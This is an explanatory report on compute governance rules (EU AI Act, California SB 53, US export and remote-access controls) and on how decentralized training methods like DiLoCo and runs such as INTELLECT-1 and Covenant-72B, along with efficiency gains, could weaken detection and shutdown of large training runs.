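# Whether decentralized training and algorithmic efficiency undermine compute governance

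## What compute governance assumes

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the computing power that AI models need. It consists of rules on the companies that rent out that power and on the chips that supply it. These rules are meant to let a government learn who is building the most capable models and, if necessary, stop them. The European Union, California and the US Commerce Department all have such rules in force.

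Two technical developments may weaken compute governance. One is decentralized training, in which machines belonging to many parties train a single model over the internet. The startup Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024. The other is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer making such gains. How much either development weakens compute governance depends on what compute governance assumes.

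### Training, compute and FLOP

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at arbitrary values. During training, the developer's software feeds the model text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each next token. The software measures the error, calculates what small change to each parameter would reduce it, and makes those changes. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well, and the developer refines it with further rounds of training.

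All of this is arithmetic. Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running a model, and its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, for which engineers have a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections takes about twice as many, which adds four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

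Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP. Analysts often express other equipment in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed.

### Why regulators chose compute

Training data, algorithms and finished models are all information, which is easy to copy and hard to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) draws on earlier policy research to identify three ways compute is different. It is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. And it is quantifiable, because a FLOP count gives a rough measure of how capable a model will be. A developer can do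 the multiplication above before training starts, so a legislature can set a compute threshold in advance, which is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

Compute has these useful properties only if three things are true of the world.

- **Premise A:** the most capable models need very large amounts of compute.
- **Premise B:** that compute sits in a few large, visible sites full of specialized chips.
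- **Premise C:** a cloud provider, chip maker or exporter can see how someone uses the compute, or can refuse to supply it.

The growth of training compute gives premise A good support. The compute used to train frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, has doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, according to figures that Ansari cites. This growth shows that developers find it worthwhile to keep buying more compute. It does not show that any particular capability will always require as much compute as it does today. If algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute needed for some dangerous capability every year, a fixed threshold will eventually miss models that have it.

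Electricity use supports premise B. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs now need well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households, and that projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Developers have put this hardware in one place because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results over very fast links. Methods that reduce this exchange remove much of the reason for a single site. Some companies have already trained models across more than one data center, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. In this multi-site training, one company controls all the sites, which are usually connected by dedicated fiber, and each site is still large enough to notice. Decentralized training could work without any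 large sites.

Decentralized training also weakens premise C. When a run takes place on machines with many owners, no single supplier sees all of it. A developer could exploit this by dividing one large run among several cloud companies, so that each sees a job of unremarkable size. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and think it would be hard to detect unless the cloud companies share information about their customers.

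However, decentralized training does not undermine premise A. It changes where the chips can be located and who can own them, but a run still needs at least as many chips as before. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to stay relevant for the foreseeable future. Efficiency gains could undermine all three premises. If premise A failed because runs had become small enough, premises B and C would also fail, since those runs would no longer need a conspicuous site or an unusual order from a cloud company.

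### Cloud-based controls

Governments can regulate compute through the companies that rent it out or through the hardware itself. Cloud-based controls give the rental companies duties such as checking customers' identities, reporting large training runs and refusing barred customers.

Cloud companies already collect much of the information that compute governance needs. To bill customers and catch fraud, they record the type of chip, the hours of use, the layout of the network and the power draw. Ansari rates governance mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative, and puts these records in the first category. However, each company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover the chips in a developer's own building.

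Some software goes further and distinguishes AI training from other work by its pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. These classifiers have reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, but only with cooperative customers. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their training as something else, the group a regulator would worry about most. The classifiers' accuracy also drops when a run is spread across several providers.

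Identity checks, modeled on the "know your customer" rules in banking, would require a cloud company to establish who a large customer is, who owns it and what it wants the compute for. One company can do this easily, but a customer it turns away can try another or buy a little from several. Egan and Heim propose that providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Ansari rates identity checks as near-term because providers have yet to coordinate.

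If a large data center doesn't rent to outside customers, a government can still detect it through electricity meters, or through infrared images that show the heat of an undeclared site. Neither method can distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

### Chip-based controls

The main chip-based control in use is the export license. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the controls also cover the machines that make such chips, including lithography systems from the Dutch company ASML. A license requirement can block a shipment, but once a chip has legally left the country, the license gives the government no way to track it, see who uses it or detect its resale elsewhere.

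An ownership registry and a location check would narrow that gap. The registry would record who holds each advanced chip. In the location check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the round-trip time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. This could expose a smuggled chip, but it would not show what the chip computes. As of mid-November 2026, American law required neither measure. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists having the Commerce Department track AI chips among several proposals before the Senate.

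The most ambitious controls would sit inside the chip and count its operations, or halt it when it reaches a limit. Ansari compares three designs. One spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for a valid license and counts down a usage allowance. Ten thousand blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof casing to monitor everything that passes in and out of the AI chip. This processor is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and how much it would slow the chip is unknown. The cheapest design would reuse the performance counters that Nvidia already builds into the H100 for debugging. Software can reach these counters through the chip's firmware, so they offer the least protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

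No working prototype of a governance-grade meter exists, so Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring R&D. Aarne and colleagues, whose estimate Ansari adopts, expect leading chip firms to need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and the chips to need another 4 years to spread widely enough to matter. If the work began at the end of 2026, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Every chip sold in the meantime would lack the meter. The delay also matters because hardware controls are practicable while a handful of firms make all the advanced chips, and Ansari judges that this period may last no longer than the development does.

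### The rules as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. EU officials can change the threshold, but the Act contains no formula for raising it as training runs grow. Some researchers already recommend raising it to 10^26.

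California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which includes later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use, and must report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

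The United States had a similar federal reporting duty from October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also covered computing clusters with a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second and internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. This definition of a cluster clearly wrote premise B into law, since machines joined over ordinary internet connections would have fallen well short of the networking speed. Another weakness, which the EU Act shares, is that the FLOP figures come from the developers themselves. Ansari finds no independent technical means of checking them in any jurisdiction he reviews.

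The newest American rule concerns Chinese companies that rent compute abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data center outside China could therefore let Chinese customers use chips that nobody could ship to them without a license, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, sold such access from data centers in Southeast Asia, and US authorities also suspect it of diverting chips into China.

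BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the detailed terms. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips anywhere in the world now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, because of the risk of diversion.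 According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, data centers, chip foundries and exporters must all investigate their customers, including indirect ownership.

The rule thus uses export licenses for chips to impose a duty on cloud computing. "Significant" compute means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of hardware speed on which an H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A customer just under it would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier. BIS also foresaw that a customer might divide its work among sites, so the limit applies to the total across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads. That wording fits multi-site training well, but it is much less clear whether it would cover a loose group of separately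 owned machines that exchange results only occasionally.

How far such controls can hold a rival back depends partly on enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, at home or by rental. It estimates that if Washington strictly enforced the limits on remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew the licenses it has granted for Nvidia's H200 chip, the American lead in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 the lead would be between fivefold and seventeenfold, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself.

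## How a model is trained over the internet, and what INTELLECT-1 showed

Premise B, that training compute is concentrated in a few large sites, depends on how much data the chips in a training run must exchange. With ordinary methods, they exchange far more than an internet connection can carry. Decentralized training became practical once researchers cut that amount several hundredfold with little loss in the model's quality.

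### The bandwidth problem

Developers speed up training by copying the model onto many nodes, each a single machine or cluster. In this method, called data parallelism, each node processes a different part of every batch, a block of training text that can run to millions of tokens. From its part, the node calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for each parameter. The nodes average their gradients, apply the result to their copies of the model, and go on to the next batch. Without this exchange, the copies would become different models.

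In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI works out what this would mean for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It assumes typical home connections, which upload at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps).

- DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per batch, that makes about 235,000 batches, with an exchange after each.
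- A gradient of 671 billion numbers at 32 bits each is about 21 trillion bits. Each node has to send that much and receive that much, or 43 trillion bits in all.
- At 60 million bits per second, one exchange takes about 8 days.
- 235,000 exchanges of 8 days each take about 5,000 years.

Adding machines would not help, since each would still have to send and receive a full-size gradient. Nodes could finish an exchange in ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

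Slow exchanges also leave expensive chips idle. Kryś and colleagues give the example of nodes that process a batch in 4 seconds and then take 60 seconds to synchronize, so they do useful work only 6.25 percent of the time. If the nodes synchronized once every 500 batches, the figure would be over 97 percent.

### DiLoCo

Simple ways of synchronizing less often severely damage the model, because the copies diverge in the meantime. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a version that works. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, and the method repeats the following round until training ends:

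1. Every node starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each node trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H batches, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and H can be several hundred.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, is the node's accumulated change over the whole round.
4. The k nodes exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
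5. In the outer step, the software applies the average to the old shared parameters. The result is the starting point of the next round.

The simplest outer step would be θ − Δ, which is the average of the nodes' models. DiLoCo instead uses a form of momentum, which carries forward part of the direction of earlier rounds. This worked much better in the researchers' tests.

DiLoCo trained a model of 150 million parameters on eight nodes, with 500 inner steps between synchronizations, and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same data and compute reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. However, the largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters.

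Google researchers later ran a controlled comparison of DiLoCo and ordinary training on models of up to 10 billion parameters, synchronizing every 30 steps. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that the error DiLoCo adds shrinks as models grow and rises with the number of copies. With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, two copies did slightly better than ordinary training and four did 0.3 percent worse. Reducing the error by even 1 percent takes a good deal of compute. Epoch AI calculates from the same results that going from one node to eight is like cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

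With DiLoCo alone, home connections would still be too slow to train the largest models. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, nodes training a model like DeepSeek-V3 need links of 324 gigabits per second (Gb/s) to spend half their time computing. Using DiLoCo to synchronize only every 300 steps lowers that to 1.7 Gb/s, still almost 30 times the speed of a 60 Mb/s connection.

### Compressing the updates

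The nodes can also send less data at each exchange. One way is quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts an update to a quarter of its size but introduces rounding errors. Another is sparsification, in which a node sends only the largest changes.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger decentralized run that combined the two. Each node sends only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 for the full block, so the update is about 146 times smaller.

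Discarding 98 percent of the numbers would lose a lot of information if the node simply forgot them. It therefore keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's update, a technique called error feedback:

message = compress(Δᵢ + 0.95 × leftover)

new leftover = Δᵢ + 0.95 × leftover − message

If a parameter needs a small correction every round, the unsent corrections add up until the total is large enough to send. Rounding errors carry forward in the same way.

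Nodes can also hide the remaining delay by sending one part of the model while they continue to train. Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo does this, and Epoch AI reports that combining it with 4-bit updates cuts the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

### Splitting the model between nodes

All of these methods require every node to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most consumer hardware once the model is large. The alternative is model parallelism, in which each node holds only some of the model's layers. Each node runs its layers and passes the intermediate results to the next node, and the corrections later travel back along the same chain. This could let a home graphics card help train a model far too big for its memory.

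However, the nodes must communicate during every batch. This matters less for bigger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the size of the intermediate results but quadruples the computation. The startup Pluralis Research has also found a way to shrink the intermediate results by up to 100 times, and has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

### The INTELLECT-1 run

INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and 8-bit updates. Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens between October 10 and November 22, 2024 (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the standard formula, less than 1 percent of the EU's threshold. Thirty compute providers took part, with up to 14 nodes on three continents running at once.

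The nodes exchanged updates every 100 steps instead of every step, and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32. Together, these changes cut traffic by a factor of 100 × 4 = 400. Smaller experiments had suggested that 500 steps would also work, but the team chose 100 to be cautious. The 100 steps took 38 minutes, and the time for each exchange depended on how far apart the nodes were.

| Location of nodes | Median exchange | Time spent computing | Share of chips' peak speed |
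|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The third column shows the "compute utilization" of 83 to 96 percent that Prime Intellect advertises. It follows from the times, since 38 minutes of work and 7 of exchange would give 84 percent, and the exact global median exchange time of 7.8 minutes gives 83. In *INTELLECT–1*, the announcement that launched the run, Prime Intellect had promised 98 percent and exchanges of under a minute.

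The last column shows a stricter measure, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that went into training the model. This share would have been 43 percent without any exchange between nodes. Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3 conventionally, according to the survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), so INTELLECT-1 was only slightly less efficient. But Meta was coordinating 16,000 chips, which is much harder than coordinating about a hundred.

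Neither measure includes interruptions, which seem to have been substantial. The run reached step 74,700 about 80 percent of the way through, which implies roughly 93,000 steps in total. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, plus the global exchange time, the steps should have taken about 30 days, but the run lasted 42. Part of the difference probably came from nodes joining, since the others waited 30 to 60 minutes while a new node downloaded the model. The team also had to restart from a saved copy once, when 4 of 12 nodes dropped out together.

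### Who and what took part

Each node was a server with eight H100s, and the run used at most 112 H100s across up to eight data centers. The nodes' connections ran at 0.5 to 4 Gb/s, roughly 8 to 70 times the speed in Epoch AI's example but still up to a thousand times slower than the links inside a data center. The run therefore tested low-bandwidth training, but it did not test whether volunteers with gaming PCs could train a model this way.

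The run also had a central organizer. Prime Intellect chose the model, data and settings, and all the nodes joined one private network. Each node signaled a master record every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent no signal for six. Lidin and colleagues classify the run as permissioned, meaning that only approved participants could join. A government that wanted to stop it would have known whom to approach, especially as a public dashboard showed its progress. Some of the hardware's owners were harder to identify, because the report's list of contributors includes individuals who appear only under online pseudonyms, alongside companies such as Hugging Face.

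### How good the model was

The best comparison is with Meta's first LLaMA models, which were trained on the same number of tokens and include sizes just below and just above INTELLECT-1's. The scores below are percentages from the technical report, and the compute figures are calculated with the standard formula. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects on which guessing scores 25, HellaSwag tests common sense, ARC-Challenge tests school science, and GSM8K consists of math word problems.

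| Model | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 | 9.7 |
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 | 13.5 |

If decentralization had not hurt performance, INTELLECT-1 should have scored between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. It did on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, though much closer to the smaller model, and it fell below both on HellaSwag and GSM8K. This is somewhat disappointing, since the LLaMA models date from 2023 and INTELLECT-1 had newer training data. When Lidin and colleagues retested it against LLaMA2-7B, it trailed on all seven benchmarks, but LLaMA2-7B had about 40 percent more training compute.

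INTELLECT-1 compares better with a newer model trained with similar compute. Epoch AI estimates from developers' published results that it is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time. That suggests a modest penalty for decentralization, but the two models are not closely matched, because Qwen's specializes in code and has less than a sixth of the parameters.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of decentralization, because Prime Intellect did not train a second copy of the model in one data center on the same data. The Google experiments made that comparison and suggest that the method itself reduces quality only slightly at this size with a few nodes, but they did not cover 14 nodes that synchronized only every 100 steps. INTELLECT-1 therefore showed that a model of this size can learn steadily over long-distance links, but how much quality it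 lost remains uncertain.

### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect trained its next model with reinforcement learning instead of text prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Generating attempts takes most of the compute, and nodes can do it without exchanging gradients. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how outside contributors generated the attempts while a trusted central cluster updated the model. The contributors did about four times as much computation as the cluster. Sending them each new version of the model, a 62-gigabyte file, took 14 minutes on average, so they worked with a slightly outdated version in the meantime. Anyone could join, and automated checks rejected faked work, but Prime Intellect still ran the system that assigned tasks.

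INTELLECT-2's training started from QwQ-32B, an existing open model, and changed it little. Its score on a 2024 math competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8 and its coding score from 66.1 to 67.8, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. But Kryś and colleagues point to independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they could not tell whether the cause was decentralization or more general problems with this kind of training.

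INTELLECT-3 is far more capable, but it is not an example of decentralized training. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it further on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips, in a run that Epoch AI describes as centralized.

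## How far internet training can scale, and what that does to oversight

INTELLECT-1 used less than 1 percent of the compute at which the EU's systemic-risk rules begin to apply. Decentralized training becomes a serious problem for regulators only if later runs grow much larger. In its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI finds that decentralized projects can overcome slow connections but are unlikely to gather as much compute as frontier developers this decade.

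### Why bandwidth is not the main limit

INTELLECT-1 used only two techniques to save bandwidth, DiLoCo and 8-bit updates, and Epoch AI calculates what others would add. Sending each number in 4 bits would halve the size of an update, and sending only a quarter of the numbers would make it 8 times smaller in total. The same connections could then serve a model 8 times larger. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so that model would take 8 × 8 = 64 times as much compute. Exchanging updates while training continues could double the model's size again, for another factor of 4. Together, these steps would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. Nobody had tested all of these techniques together at that scale, and Epoch AI expects some of them to fail.

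Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI released in March 2026, supports this optimism. Lidin and colleagues report that its nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates, so they spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. INTELLECT-1's nodes needed about 8 minutes per exchange for a model one-seventh the size. Covenant's figures assume an upload speed of 110 megabits per second, less than twice that of the typical home connection in Epoch AI's example. But a home computer would not have been enough, because each participant needed a server with at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips that are each a little over twice as fast as an H100.

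Anyone with such a server could join, including untrustworthy participants, so a validator program tested samples of the updates on small amounts of text. It penalized participants whose updates failed to reduce the model's error, or who seemed to have copied someone else's work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them.

Adding nodes also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimated that eight nodes need 1.5 times as much compute as a single data center to produce an equally good model. If each further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 nodes would need about 6 times as much. This is a long extrapolation from experiments with at most eight nodes. Covenant AI avoided the question by using no more than 20 updates per round.

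### Whether decentralized runs are catching up

The largest decentralized runs in Epoch AI's analysis used roughly 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. However, decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing 5-fold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 every year:

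gap after t years = 1,000 / 4^t

Since 4^5 is 1,024, the gap would close in about five years, at the end of 2030. Epoch AI says five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. A sixfold loss of efficiency would add more than a year before decentralized models were as good.

The runs since 2024 have not kept to this trend. The compute figures below come from the standard formula.

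| Decentralized run | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

Covenant-72B took 8 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished about 16 months earlier. Compute therefore grew about 5-fold a year, no faster than at the frontier. At 20-fold a year, the increase would have been about 50-fold. Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, but the gap between decentralized and frontier runs has probably widened. If frontier runs kept growing 5-fold a year after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, about 10,000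 times Covenant-72B's total.

Covenant-72B is still much better than earlier decentralized models. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much data. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have enjoyed using a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

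Later projects have not clearly exceeded it. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3 of Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing compute. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far larger model on the same subnet, but the model that Subnet 3 produced that summer had only 8.6 billion parameters. Its model card, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, describes a 70-day contest in which each participant took the best model so far, trained it alone, and won if the result made measurably smaller errors. The winning model scored 75.3 on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. This approach needs very little bandwidth, but it wastes compute, since only 203 of 2,163 attempts succeeded. The card doesn't give the total compute.

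Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B to test whether participants could manage with less hardware. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that a server suitable for Covenant-72B costs about $50 an hour, so "almost no one can join". Macrocosmos split its model into 16 parts, each small enough for a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for about $1.25 an hour. It used 48 of these chips in five American data centers and trained at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. The company stopped after two days because of the cost, so Orion-100B demonstrates a method but is not a finished model.

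### Who would supply the compute

At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, the world had AI hardware equal to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data center held less than 2 percent of it. In principle, a decentralized project could train a frontier model on chips that would otherwise sit idle. Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks to judge how much of this hardware owners might contribute.

Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins for medical research, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), which is similar to the training compute of GPT-4.

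In practice, this hardware would achieve much less. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's raw speed does not translate directly to AI training. The project used about 280,000 graphics cards, each on average less than a hundredth as fast as an H100. Most such cards could not hold a large model, so they would have to split it between them and communicate during every batch, whereas Folding@home's volunteers could run their simulations separately. Those volunteers were also helping medical research and might not donate as much to train a language model.

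The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, because their chips can do only the calculation that Bitcoin requires, but according to Epoch AI the same sum would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's miners, however, bought their machines because the network pays them in a currency they can sell. A training network would need an equally reliable way to pay its contributors, but most decentralized projects give their models away.

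Covenant-72B's reported settings imply about 80 days of training, which would cost roughly $2 million at Cruz's price of $50 an hour per participant. Matching Grok 4's compute at that rate would cost about $2 billion, not counting any efficiency lost by adding nodes. According to Kryś and colleagues, the leading decentralized AI startups had raised a total of about $145 million by mid-2025.

From the two comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their current compute, and that rapid growth could therefore last 3 to 6 years. That seems too long, because at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to 6 years fits growth of 4-fold a year, which is the rate at which the gap with the frontier closes. With the shorter times, decentralized projects would run out of hardware while the frontier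 was still about 20 times ahead in the best case and more than 100 times ahead in the worst. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that they will not catch up this decade.

### Multi-site training by one company

Frontier developers can afford very large training runs but struggle to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run that would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. The plan places data centers near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber.

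These sites could exchange a full gradient after every batch, so they would not need DiLoCo. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that communication adds at most 5 days to the run. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 100 million times the speed of the home connection in the earlier example. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

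Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus when it can get enough power, because multi-site runs are more complicated and less reliable. But *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are now outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites in different regions. New training methods may make multi-site runs easier. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes clusters that train independently and send updates to a central synchronizer without waiting for one another. The resulting models performed about as well as those from ordinary training, even when the researchers deliberately caused constant hardware failures.

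Multi-site training has little effect on a government's ability to find frontier developers. In Epoch AI's plan, the smallest site would use 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 chips. One company would control all the sites, and it would need permits for the buildings and the fiber. A regulator would have to add up the compute at different sites, as the new BIS rule does for "linked data centers".

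### What oversight loses

Decentralized training by many parties causes more difficulty. Kryś and colleagues identify three problems.

- **Detection:** a run on many small clusters has no single large site that a government could notice from its power use.
- **Shutdown:** in a fully peer-to-peer network, the remaining machines would reorganize and continue if some dropped out, so no one party could stop the run.
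- **Splitting between providers:** compute structuring, or dividing a run among cloud companies, becomes much more practical. Investigators with records from several companies might notice the clusters exchanging data, but the customer could probably disguise the traffic.

The shutdown problem is still partly hypothetical, since no training network had become fully peer-to-peer when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B went further than INTELLECT-1 by letting anyone join, but it still relied on the validator to choose updates and on the American company Cloudflare to store them. Either would have given a government a way to interrupt the run. A network that expected interference could try to replace both.

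Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a more basic objection, that AI compute is just distributed computing. If so, an effective rule on AI compute would have to cover a great deal of ordinary computing. That depends on how specialized the hardware is and how few people own it. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz write in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites. A government could monitor those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information to expose a customer who divided a training run among them.

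This is a good answer for frontier models but a weaker one for smaller models that might still be dangerous. As Epoch AI points out, rules that depend on large data centers cannot reach models that decentralized projects can train. Those models are currently far below any legal threshold. Covenant-72B used about 5 percent of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold and 0.5 percent of that needed to reach California's. A future network that matched Folding@home's theoretical 2 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning requires less communication than ordinary training, so companies may rely less on large sites and dedicated fiber.

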